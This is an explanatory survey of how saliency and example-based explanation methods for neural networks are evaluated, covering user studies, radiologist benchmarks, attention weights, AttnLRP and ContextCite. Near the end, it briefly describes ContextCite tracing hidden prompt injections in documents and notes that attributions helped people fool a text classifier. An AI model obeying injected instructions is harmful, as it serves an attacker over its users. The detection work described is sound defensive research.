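| (0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) | 0.67 | 3 |

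The best match has an output of 2, the same as (2, 1). The next two are almost equally similar to the input, but their outputs are 5 and 0. Cosine similarity also ignores the overall size of the activations, so the input (4, 2) would be a perfect match even though its output is 4.

The similarity ExMatchina uses doesn't depend on the output weights. Randomising those weights in an image network, for example, would ruin the predictions but leave the examples unchanged. Guided backpropagation did badly on the randomisation tests because it was similarly insensitive to the later layers.

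In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested the cosine similarity of activations in the last hidden layer, a measure similar to ExMatchina's. It passed their randomisation test because the ranking of the training examples changed when they replaced the trained network with a random one. But replacing the whole network doesn't show whether the ranking depends on the output layer.

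In another test, Hanawa and colleagues checked whether the most similar example belonged to the class the network predicted. It did 89% of the time. They then randomly merged the classes of their datasets into two groups, trained networks to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the most similar example came from the same original class as the input. It did 64% of the time, compared with 62% when they compared the raw inputs without a network. The best measure compared how the two examples would change the network's weights in training, and scored 99.6% and 75% on the two tests. These tests concern plausibility, since a network trained only on the merged groups may not have learned to distinguish the original classes.

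### The results

The table shows how often participants chose each method when it was one of the two options.

| Method | Images | Text | Audio | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExMatchina | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

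Every comparison has one winner and one loser, and each method appeared in the same number of comparisons, so the win rates for a task must average 50%. ExMatchina's wins therefore lower the other methods' rates. In the image task, each of the other five methods was compared with ExMatchina in about a fifth of its comparisons. Together they won only about one in ten of these, which lowers their average win rate to 42%.

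A rate near 50% can therefore hide a clear preference. If Grad-CAM++ and LIME each lost to ExMatchina as often as the other methods did, they must have won about 61% and 57% of their other comparisons on images. The rates also can't be compared directly between tasks. LIME rose from 47.7% on images to 70.4% on text partly because ExMatchina did badly on text.

The 95% confidence intervals extend between 2.5 and 5.3 percentage points on either side of each rate. They are about as wide as they would be if all the responses were independent, but each person answered between 6 and 15 questions and may have had consistent tastes, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. ExMatchina's lead on images, audio and heartbeats is too big for this to matter, but the two-point difference between Grad-CAM++ and saliency maps on audio is too small to mean much.

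Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that ExMatchina did well because its examples nearly always resembled the input. For photographs, they often showed the same kind of object in a similar position and at a similar size. For tweets, the connection could be hard to see. The examples for a tweet about cooking with a stepfather included one about jogging with a mother and another about a glee club party. LIME coloured the words by sentiment, usually in line with people's intuition. *Comparables XAI* (2026) likewise found that users preferred closer examples and considered distant ones less reliable. This explanation fits the results, but Jeyakumar and colleagues didn't vary how similar the examples were to test it.

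### What a preference measures

People may reject a map because it faithfully shows that the network relied on something they didn't expect. Jeyakumar and colleagues describe a photograph of an airplane for which a map highlights the sky. If the network used the sky, the map is right, but a person may prefer one that highlights the airplane. Some maps for audio emphasised stretches without speech, and some for heartbeats emphasised the flat line between beats. A participant who finds such a map strange can't tell whether the method has failed or the network relies on something strange.

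ExMatchina avoids this kind of rejection because it doesn't claim that any particular feature mattered. Its examples are evidence of what the network treats as alike, but the viewer has to guess why. For an airplane in the sky, ExMatchina would probably show other airplanes in the sky. One viewer could conclude that the network had recognised the wings and another that it had recognised the blue background, and both could be satisfied. Poché and colleagues make the same point with two red, round objects. A person may think that the colour makes them similar, when the network is responding to the shape.

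People's preferences also depend on their task. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, showed people plates of food and a simulated AI's judgement of whether the fat content exceeded a given level. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. When participants had to predict the AI's answer, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar plates. When another group had to judge the fat content themselves, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients.

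In the second group, people liked the examples less but did better with them. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with examples and 48% with ingredients. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the ingredient lists demanding to check, so they relied on the AI's answer instead. Participants in the Jeyakumar study only compared explanations, and they might have chosen differently if they had used the explanations to make decisions.

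Jeyakumar and colleagues caution that their results show only which methods appeal most to people without knowledge of machine learning, not which are inherently superior. In the abstract, however, they describe a broader aim of finding out which methods "are better in explaining model decisions". They also warn that explanation by example needs suitable training data and can expose private information in it. For example, a hospital that explained one patient's ECG by showing another's would have to protect the second patient's identity.

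### The reviewers' objections

NeurIPS (2020) accepted the study and published its four reviews. One reviewer objected that the questionnaire never defined "better". Some participants may have chosen the explanation that was easier to read, and others the one that made the prediction seem more likely. The reviewer also thought participants should have had time to become familiar with the methods' outputs before choosing.

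Two reviewers questioned whether laypeople should judge explanations of ECGs. One called the question ill-posed for any data that requires special knowledge, and wasn't surprised that people preferred examples to marks on a waveform they couldn't interpret. A person who knows nothing about heartbeats can still see that two traces look alike. ExMatchina's 84.8% on this task is therefore weak evidence of what a cardiologist would want.

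The choice of display may also have affected the results. A reviewer asked whether SHAP would have done better at a higher resolution, or the heat maps with fewer colours, and suggested testing several displays for each method. A poor colour scheme for one method can't explain why ExMatchina won three tasks against several rivals. But all its rivals drew their results over the input, so the results don't show whether participants preferred examples or just disliked marked-up pictures and waveforms.

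The reviewer who called the question ill-posed thought that ExMatchina might have an unfair advantage. It matches whole activation patterns, and a photograph of another airplane looks like a good explanation whether or not the network used the sky. The reviewer asked whether the researchers had checked that the sky was also the most important region in the retrieved photographs. They could have checked by computing saliency maps for those photographs.

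The study did not test whether seeing an explanation improved participants' understanding of the network. The reviewer recommended a design like that of *Why do These Match?* (2019), in which people guess which of two image pairs a network scores as the better match, some with explanations and some without. The group without explanations shows how well people can guess from the pictures alone.

After reading the researchers' response, this reviewer still found the conclusions of limited practical use and "possibly misleading". Another kept their rating of borderline accept. The summary that NeurIPS published with the reviews recommends acceptance, because three of the four reviewers found the study interesting enough even as a first step.

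### Later comparisons of examples and heat maps

A year later, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared how well people used examples and heat maps. In the study, 320 laypeople decided whether an image network's predicted label was correct. Each participant saw the network's confidence and at most one type of explanation. The examples were the three training pictures of the predicted class whose activations in the last convolutional layer were closest to the input's. ExMatchina's formula searches all classes, not just the predicted one.

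| Shown with the predicted label | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation is a heat-map method that searches for the small set of pixels giving the predicted class the highest score. On ImageNet, examples were significantly better than Grad-CAM, but on dog breeds, people shown examples did significantly worse than those who saw only the model's confidence.

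The researchers had altered a third of the pictures with adversarial attacks. The examples for an altered dog often showed a nearly identical breed, which made people more likely to accept the wrong label. On unaltered dog pictures, the examples gave the best result of any method, at 82.9%, when easy and hard cases were weighted by how often they occur. Examples also did better than Grad-CAM in a smaller test with machine learning researchers, by 76.7% to 68.0%, but only six people used the examples and five used the heat maps.

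The ImageNet result supports the participants' choice in the Jeyakumar study up to a point. In one case, the network labelled a bee eater (a kind of bird) as a lorikeet. Pictures of lorikeets showed different colouring, so the user could reject the label, whereas a heat map would just have highlighted the bird. But the pictures helped by showing what lorikeets look like, as a good field guide could have done, and they didn't reveal why the network had made the mistake.

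Convincing explanations can also mislead people. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that in user studies, explanations by example often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, even incorrect ones. Buçinca and colleagues found that examples helped people notice errors more than lists of ingredients did, but they did not compare examples with giving no explanation.

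Researchers still use preference tests to promote new heat maps. In *ShapBPT* (2026), 20 people ranked four methods by helpfulness, and the new method came first. Participants said they liked its clear, crisp presentation. The paper calls the study small and preliminary. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) asked participants which of four heat maps was the "clearest and most accurate", and told them to favour those that correctly identified the relevant pixels. Participants could judge which pixels showed the object but could not know which ones the network had used.

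Some researchers combine examples with attributions, so that the viewer doesn't have to guess what the examples have in common. Poché and colleagues describe a method called COLE that searches for training examples with similar saliency maps, so its choice of examples is only as faithful as the maps. *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) marks important features in the examples, and notes that no substantial user study had yet shown whether such highlighting helps people. The ECG interface of Suresh, Lewis and colleagues (2021) instead shows an input's nearest neighbours beside an editor, where the user can alter the heartbeat and see how the network's output changes.

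## Whether maps help people do a task

The Jeyakumar study recorded which explanations people preferred, but someone can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Other researchers therefore give people a task and measure how well they do it with a map. In simulation tasks, people predict the network's output for new inputs (forward simulation) or for an altered version of an input whose output they already know (counterfactual simulation). In other studies, people judge whether a prediction is wrong, choose the better of two networks, or make their own decision with a network's help.

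People can draw wrong conclusions from a correct map. For example, someone who sees that the small network's gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 2) may wrongly predict that setting x1 to zero will leave the output unchanged.

### Why the comparison group matters

To test whether saliency maps help people predict a network's answers, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task without maps. If the network is usually right, people who see maps could predict 80% of its answers correctly by naming the object in each picture, without help from the maps.

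In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, so that people who guessed the true label would match the model only half the time. In forward simulation, they also withheld explanations for the test inputs, because an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. LIME's explanations, for example, include a predicted probability.

The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In forward simulation, each participant studied 16 of a network's predictions and then guessed its output for up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and guessed the outputs again. Counterfactual simulation also had a round without explanations followed by a round with them.

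Across both kinds of simulation, LIME raised participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval ±8.8), from an average of 70.7% before explanations, when the network predicted people's income from a table of personal data. For a network that classified film reviews, LIME added only 1.0 point. Anchors had no clear effect for either network. In one counterfactual question, its if-then rule depended on the word "bittersweet", which the altered review no longer contained, so the rule gave no guidance.

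LIME's gain on the income data had a p-value of 0.014. Even this result is tentative, because Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two datasets, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005. They also found no evidence that participants' higher ratings of the explanations were associated with more correct predictions.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that everyone saw the examples without explanations first, so practice could account for an improvement. The other methods produced only small changes on the same data, which suggests that practice added little, but using separate groups of participants would rule out this explanation.

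### When maps helped

Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, each assigned to one condition. Participants studied five pictures with a network's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures shown without maps. They did this three times. During training, some participants saw no maps, and others saw maps that marked conspicuous parts of the picture but were made without any information from the network. The second group controlled for the possibility that any map makes people pay more attention.

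Each of the three tasks had about 240 participants. One network distinguished huskies from wolves using the background, another distinguished leaves from two families, and a third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows accuracy relative to the group without maps, so 1.10 means accuracy was 10% higher.

| Map shown during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
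| Ignores the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from 61.6% without a map to 82.5%, and occlusion and SmoothGrad also improved it significantly. For leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients improved accuracy significantly. No method helped with foxes.

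Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which regions influenced the network's decision but not what mattered about them. Highlighting the background can be enough to reveal that a network relies on snow, but highlighting a fox's ears doesn't show whether their shape, size or colour mattered. They estimated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the three tasks also differed in other ways, including the network's accuracy and how much participants already knew.

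Usefulness did not increase with faithfulness as measured by a deletion test, and some of the least useful maps had the best deletion scores. A better deletion score therefore doesn't guarantee that a map will help people. This doesn't show that faithfulness is unimportant, because deletion tests are flawed measures of it.

### Guessing and detecting errors

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, found that maps made people worse at guessing a network's mistakes. Online workers saw an ImageNet picture and its correct label, and had to choose which of five other labels the network had wrongly given it. Some workers also saw five maps: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three from extremal perturbation.

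Two experiments involved 150 workers in total. In the first, workers' accuracy was 73% with maps and 81% without, but the two conditions used different pictures and most workers took part in both. The second used the same 200 pictures for two separate groups, and accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. When the network had confused two similar-looking things, accuracy was 66% with maps and 84% without. When the background had apparently caused the mistake, it was 41% with maps and 59% without. Accuracy was slightly higher with maps, though not significantly, when the network had relied on only part of the object or on another object in the picture.

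The other wrong options were random ImageNet labels, so workers could often find the answer by choosing the label that best fit the object. More than half of the pictures in the second experiment were of this kind. The maps may have distracted workers from a strategy that already worked. Shen and Huang also showed all five maps together, so workers could have overlooked a useful one.

Nguyen and colleagues asked people to judge whether a network's label was correct. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, accepting every label above a fixed confidence level gave the right decision 80.8% of the time. People who saw the label and the network's confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heat map were right up to 88.8% of the time.

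Some of the apparent gain of about four points from the maps came from directing people's attention to the object or from making them more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues had included a heat map from a separate program that marks the most conspicuous object and uses no information about the network being explained. People who saw this map also beat the confidence rule by at least about six points, so they did better than people who saw only the label and confidence. They rejected more labels, which is why caution could explain some of the gain.

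On ordinary dog pictures, people with heat maps did worse than the confidence rule, which was right 81.1% of the time. Few of them knew the breeds well enough to correct the network. In the combined test of ordinary and altered dog pictures, people shown extremal perturbation maps also did significantly worse than people shown only the network's confidence.

### Recognising the network's choice

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 people each, covering Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be interpretable. In one task, people saw a bird, a Grad-CAM map and an unnamed predicted class, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but there was no comparison group without explanations, so it isn't clear how much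 the maps increased people's trust in the predictions.

In their main task, the researchers showed people four maps of the same picture, each for a different class, and asked them to choose the one for the correct class. They hid the class names so that people couldn't rely on their own knowledge. A group without maps could only have guessed, so the results are compared with chance, which is 25%. The researchers also asked people to choose the map for the class they thought the network had predicted.

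| Grad-CAM task | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Birds: find the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Birds: find the network's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet: find the correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet: find the network's choice | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misidentified a bird, people using the maps could identify its choice more than half the time, but they found the correct class no more often than chance. The maps gave them some information about the network's choice, but not about whether it was right. A faithful map could still produce this result, because a network that mistakes one bird for another may have found what looks like good evidence.

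### A map that contains the answer

If maps don't help, either they misrepresent the network or people can't extract the information they need. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, tried to separate these possibilities by testing SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM alongside an artificial "oracle" map, drawn by rules that made it highly informative about the answers. If people can't use even the oracle map, making maps more faithful won't be enough to help them.

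The researchers recruited 43 people with some experience of machine learning and analysed the results of 42. In the model selection task, one network detected trains and buses, while the other responded to cars, vans and trucks instead because the researchers had trained it on wrongly labelled pictures. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which network was more likely to classify each of 12 pictures correctly and answered three questions about which one a company should deploy.

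The other task was counterfactual simulation. Participants saw a picture and the network's prediction, and said whether the prediction would change if the researchers blurred a rectangle covering 36% of the picture. The oracle map highlighted a vehicle if the network had detected a train or bus, and was random speckle if it hadn't. The speckle was meant to show that blurring would not change a negative prediction. In the model selection task, the difference between the two networks' oracle maps always indicated the correct answer.

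One group saw no maps. The others saw one kind of map, either only with the training examples or with the test questions too.

| Map | Model selection | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
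| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

None of the differences from the group without maps was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The closest was the fall to 48.9% among people who saw SmoothGrad maps throughout (p = 0.010, against a threshold of 0.0083). People shown the oracle map still got about a quarter of the model selection questions wrong.

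A lack of faithfulness can't explain those errors, because the map contained the information. The researchers hadn't told participants the oracle's rules, and participants interpreted it in very different ways. One thought a network was looking for "long horizontal smears". People may need to learn how to read a map before a more accurate one can help them. The oracle isn't a faithful explanation, however, since the researchers designed it around the answers rather than computing it from the network's weights.

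With about six people in each group, the study is too small to show that the oracle was useless. Its confidence intervals include an improvement of about 20 points on either task. The intervals are about as wide as they would be if every answer were independent, but each person gave 12 or 15 answers, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

Im and colleagues report that explanations helped people describe the networks more accurately, but their figures support this only for the oracle in model selection. In that task, 41.7% of people with the oracle mentioned that one network mistook cars for trains or buses, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM. In counterfactual simulation, 83.3% of people without maps noticed that blurring never changed a negative prediction, compared with 33.3% of those with the oracle and 12.5% of those with the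 other maps. These percentages come from small groups, and the 83.3% is five people out of six. The maps may have drawn attention to individual pictures and away from a simple pattern across them.

### Agreement with radiologists

Medical researchers often test maps against experts' markings instead of giving experts a task. For the CheXlocalize benchmark, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in a test set of 668 chest X-rays, and three other radiologists drew their own outlines for comparison. The researchers turned the maps from seven methods into outlines and measured the overlap:

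overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside either outline

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven saliency methods, but its average overlap was 24.0% lower than that of the comparison radiologists. It was 76.2% lower for lung lesions, but Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two of the ten findings. In a more lenient test, which requires only that the brightest point fall inside the outline, Grad-CAM was 29.4% worse on average. Its maps were least accurate for small findings and complicated shapes. This is partly expected, because Grad-CAM's coarse grid has to cover an X-ray that may be 2,000 pixels wide.

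When a map overlaps poorly with the radiologists' outline, the method may have misrepresented the network, or the network may have used something outside the outline, such as a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray. For example, the network was very good at detecting implanted devices and tubes, but the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on one only 35.5% of the time, and the benchmark can't show whether the network or the map was responsible. Agreement with experts therefore measures plausibility, as the localisation tests on photographs do.

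*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) compared maps with annotated boxes at three sites, using two network architectures and three explanation methods. It concludes that overlap between a map and a box should not count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. One result reversed depending on the site, which a study at one hospital would have missed. Poolpol and colleagues likewise conclude from their breast scans that an explanation's clinical plausibility can't establish its quality.

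Researchers still use expert grades as evidence for saliency maps. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), one radiologist graded 116 heat maps from 1 to 5 by how well the bright area matched the disease. The paper argues for its attention maps over Grad-CAM, which it says doesn't reflect the model's actual decision pathway. The radiologist's grades can't show whether the attention maps reflect that pathway.

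### Recent studies with clinicians

Recent medical studies are encouraging but don't settle whether maps help clinicians. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of 16 medical professionals in which traditional colour schemes for heat maps gave higher diagnostic accuracy and confidence. This is useful for designing a display, but comparing colour schemes doesn't show whether people would do as well without a map. In another study in the survey, 12 radiology residents rated explanations for qualities such as understandability and helpfulness, which measures their opinions rather than their performance.

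*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of professional sleep scorers, cites a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues on AI-assisted radiography. Radiologists who saw explanations based on features of the individual image were more accurate than those who saw typical examples of a class. By contrast, the laypeople did better with examples on ImageNet, though the tasks and explanations were different. The radiography experiment compared two kinds of explanation, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with no explanation.

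The evidence conflicts on whether explanations help experienced or less experienced users more. According to the sleep study's review of earlier work, Gaube and colleagues found in 2023 that less experienced clinicians benefited the most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. According to the survey, however, a system called Judicial AI improved accuracy and confidence particularly among experienced users, while less experienced users found it more mentally demanding.

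In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed saliency maps for a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were too broad, fell in the wrong places or covered only part of the relevant area. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. But their distrust may not predict how they would act. The sleep study cites work from 2021 in which clinicians expressed scepticism about an AI's advice but relied on it anyway.

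## Attributing a language model's output to its input tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. A saliency map for such a model gives every input token a score, usually shown as a coloured highlight. The methods for images mostly carry over, but a word can't change by a small amount as a pixel's brightness can, and an answer consists of many outputs instead of one class score.

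### One score per token

The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Software can compute a gradient for each of these numbers, but must then combine the gradients into one score for the token. Suppose the two features of the small network were the embedding of a single word. At (1, 2) the gradient is (−1, 3). Adding the absolute values gives a score of 4, known as the gradient norm. Multiplying each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adding the results gives −1 + 6 = 5, known as gradient times input. Of the two scores, only gradient times input can be negative and so show that a word counted against the output.

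Both scores describe the effect of small changes to the word's embedding, and the points nearby usually don't correspond to any word. A high score therefore doesn't show what would happen if someone replaced the word with another.

The user also has to choose which output to explain. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole response. To explain a single statement, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability of that statement given the context, the question and the response so far. Including the response so far can hide a source. If the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the age follows from the sentence before it, so deleting the birth year from the source document may barely affect the age's probability. The problem is probably worse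 for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

### The dispute over attention weights

Many language networks contain a mechanism called attention, which seems to offer a ready-made saliency map. It gives each position t in the text a weight α_t and combines the network's internal values h_t at those positions:

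summary = Σ over t of α_t·h_t

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so they might be read as each word's share of the decision. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that this reading holds only if the weights agree with other measures of importance and different weights would produce a different prediction.

The experiments mainly used recurrent networks, which read text word by word and carry information from one position to the next. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across the datasets, where 1 means that both rank the words in the same order. The average correlation between attention and the effect of removing one word at a time ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and word removal agreed better with each other than either did with attention. In a simpler network that processed each word separately,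 the correlation between attention and gradients was higher, at 0.48 to 0.84.

Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative ones emphasised "was", but the network's output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

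One likely reason is that a recurrent network spreads information across positions. If the internal values at two positions are both 3, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) both give a weighted average of 3. The value at "was" may also contain information about "waste", so a weight on a position isn't necessarily a weight on the word there.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could provide one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't refute it.

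They first checked whether the networks needed attention at all. With equal weights on every position, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on medical records of diabetes. Datasets like the news articles can't be used to settle the dispute, since "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. To see whether the weights contained useful information about words, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple network that processed each word in isolation. The table shows its F1 scores.

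| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly not arbitrary, although the alternative weights worked just as well on anaemia. But weights that help a second network don't necessarily reflect how the first made its predictions. The experiment shows that attention tends to pick out informative words, but not how much the original prediction depended on them.

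The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same kind of training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the training failed to produce different weights.

Current language models are transformers, which have many layers with many attention mechanisms in each, so a user must also decide how to combine them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged them all, which performed nearly as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

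### AttnLRP: rules for the parts of a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs extra rules for transformers because these models multiply signals together. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the blocks between them.

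Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, supply rules for the remaining operations. Suppose attention gives two tokens the weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their internal values are 4 and 8. The output is 3 + 2 = 5. With a relevance of 5 at the output, the backward pass works as follows:

1. **Sum.** The two products receive 3 and 2, their shares of the output.
2. **Multiplication.** Each product splits its relevance equally between its two factors. The attention weights receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the values.
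3. **Softmax.** The attention weights come from raw scores x through the softmax function. Each raw score receives x_i·(r_i − s_i·Σr), where r_i is the relevance of its weight, s_i is the weight itself and Σr is the total relevance of the weights. Here the raw scores could be 1.10 and 0, which receive about −0.41 and 0.
4. **Normalisation.** Transformers also rescale their signals between layers. AttnLRP treats the scaling factor as a constant and passes the relevance through unchanged.

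The negative score in the third step makes sense because raising the first raw score would move attention from the value 8 to the value 4 and lower the output. The weights received 2.5, but the two raw scores together receive −0.41, and the rule assigns the difference to a constant term. An earlier method, CP-LRP, stops at the softmax, so it gives a token no relevance for attracting attention.

Achtibat and colleagues replaced tokens in order of importance, once from the most important and once from the least, and measured the area between the two output curves. Higher is better, and a random order should score about zero. These are their results for Llama 2-7b:

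| Method | Film reviews | Next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention combined across layers | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| The same, weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Attention alone did worse than a random order on both tasks, but weighting it by gradients made it one of the best methods. AttnLRP did best, though its inventors ran the comparison, which has the usual weaknesses of deletion tests. They also tested question answering with the model Mixtral 8x7b. AttnLRP's highest-scored token was part of the marked answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. Like the localisation tests on photographs, this test measures plausibility.

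AttnLRP takes much less compute than removing one token at a time, which requires 1,000 forward passes for a text of 1,000 tokens. AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass, even in a version that saves memory by recomputing some values.

The equal split, however, violates implementation invariance, because the relevance each signal receives depends on how the multiplications are grouped. If a network multiplies three signals as (a·b)·c, then c receives half the relevance and a and b receive a quarter each. If it computes a·(b·c), a receives half, even though the output is identical. Later work has also looked for gaps in LRP for transformers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls attribution to token positions a missing ingredient, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines disagreement between LRP and the effect of removing one token at a time.

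### ContextCite: removing sentences and fitting a linear model

ContextCite tries to find which parts of a document led a model to write a statement. It resembles LIME, with sentences in place of superpixels:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Choose random subsets of them, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. The usual number of subsets is 32.
3. For each subset, compute the probability p that the model would write the original statement.
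4. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
5. Fit a linear model with lasso regression, which sets most weights to zero. The remaining weights are the scores.

If adding one sentence raises the statement's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 regardless of which other sentences are present, that sentence's score is about 4.4, or slightly less because lasso shrinks the weights.

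Thirty-two subsets can be enough for a document with many more sentences than that, because a statement usually depends on only a few of them. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, and two of them accounted for most of the response. The number of subsets needed grows in proportion to the number of relevant sentences, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

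Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering question answering and news summaries. They measured how much the statement's probability fell when they removed the top one, three or five sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of removing random sets. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat attention, gradient norms, similarity of meaning and the removal of one sentence at a time. ContextCite also gets its scores by removing sentences, so these tests suit it better than they suit gradients, but they are still the right tests for a user who wants to know what removing a sentence would do.

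The scores show what influenced the model, which may differ from what supports its answer. If the model misread a sentence, that sentence should get a high score even though it contradicts the answer. A sentence that supports the answer may get a low score if the model had already learned the fact in training.

The scores can miss information that is repeated in the context. Suppose ten sentences contain the same fact and the model needs only one of them. A random subset leaves out all ten about once in 1,024 times, so the chance that any of 32 subsets does so is only about 3%. The ten sentences will therefore probably score near zero, even though the model relied on the fact. Users can check for a poor fit by testing the linear model on a few subsets held out from fitting.

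ContextCite can also help find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to control the model's response. It ranked the injected text first more than 95% of the time, although two of the test sets contained only 20 and 22 attacks. In one apparent failure, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed this to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model still refused after the researchers removed the injection, so the method had probably found the real cause.

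These evaluations of AttnLRP and ContextCite used models from 2023 and 2024. Their rankings may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

### Helping people find a classifier's failures

Casper doubts that saliency methods tell engineers much that they couldn't learn from test data, but credits them with one practical success. Ziegler and colleagues (2022) showed that token attributions could help people fool a text classifier by indicating where to change an existing example.

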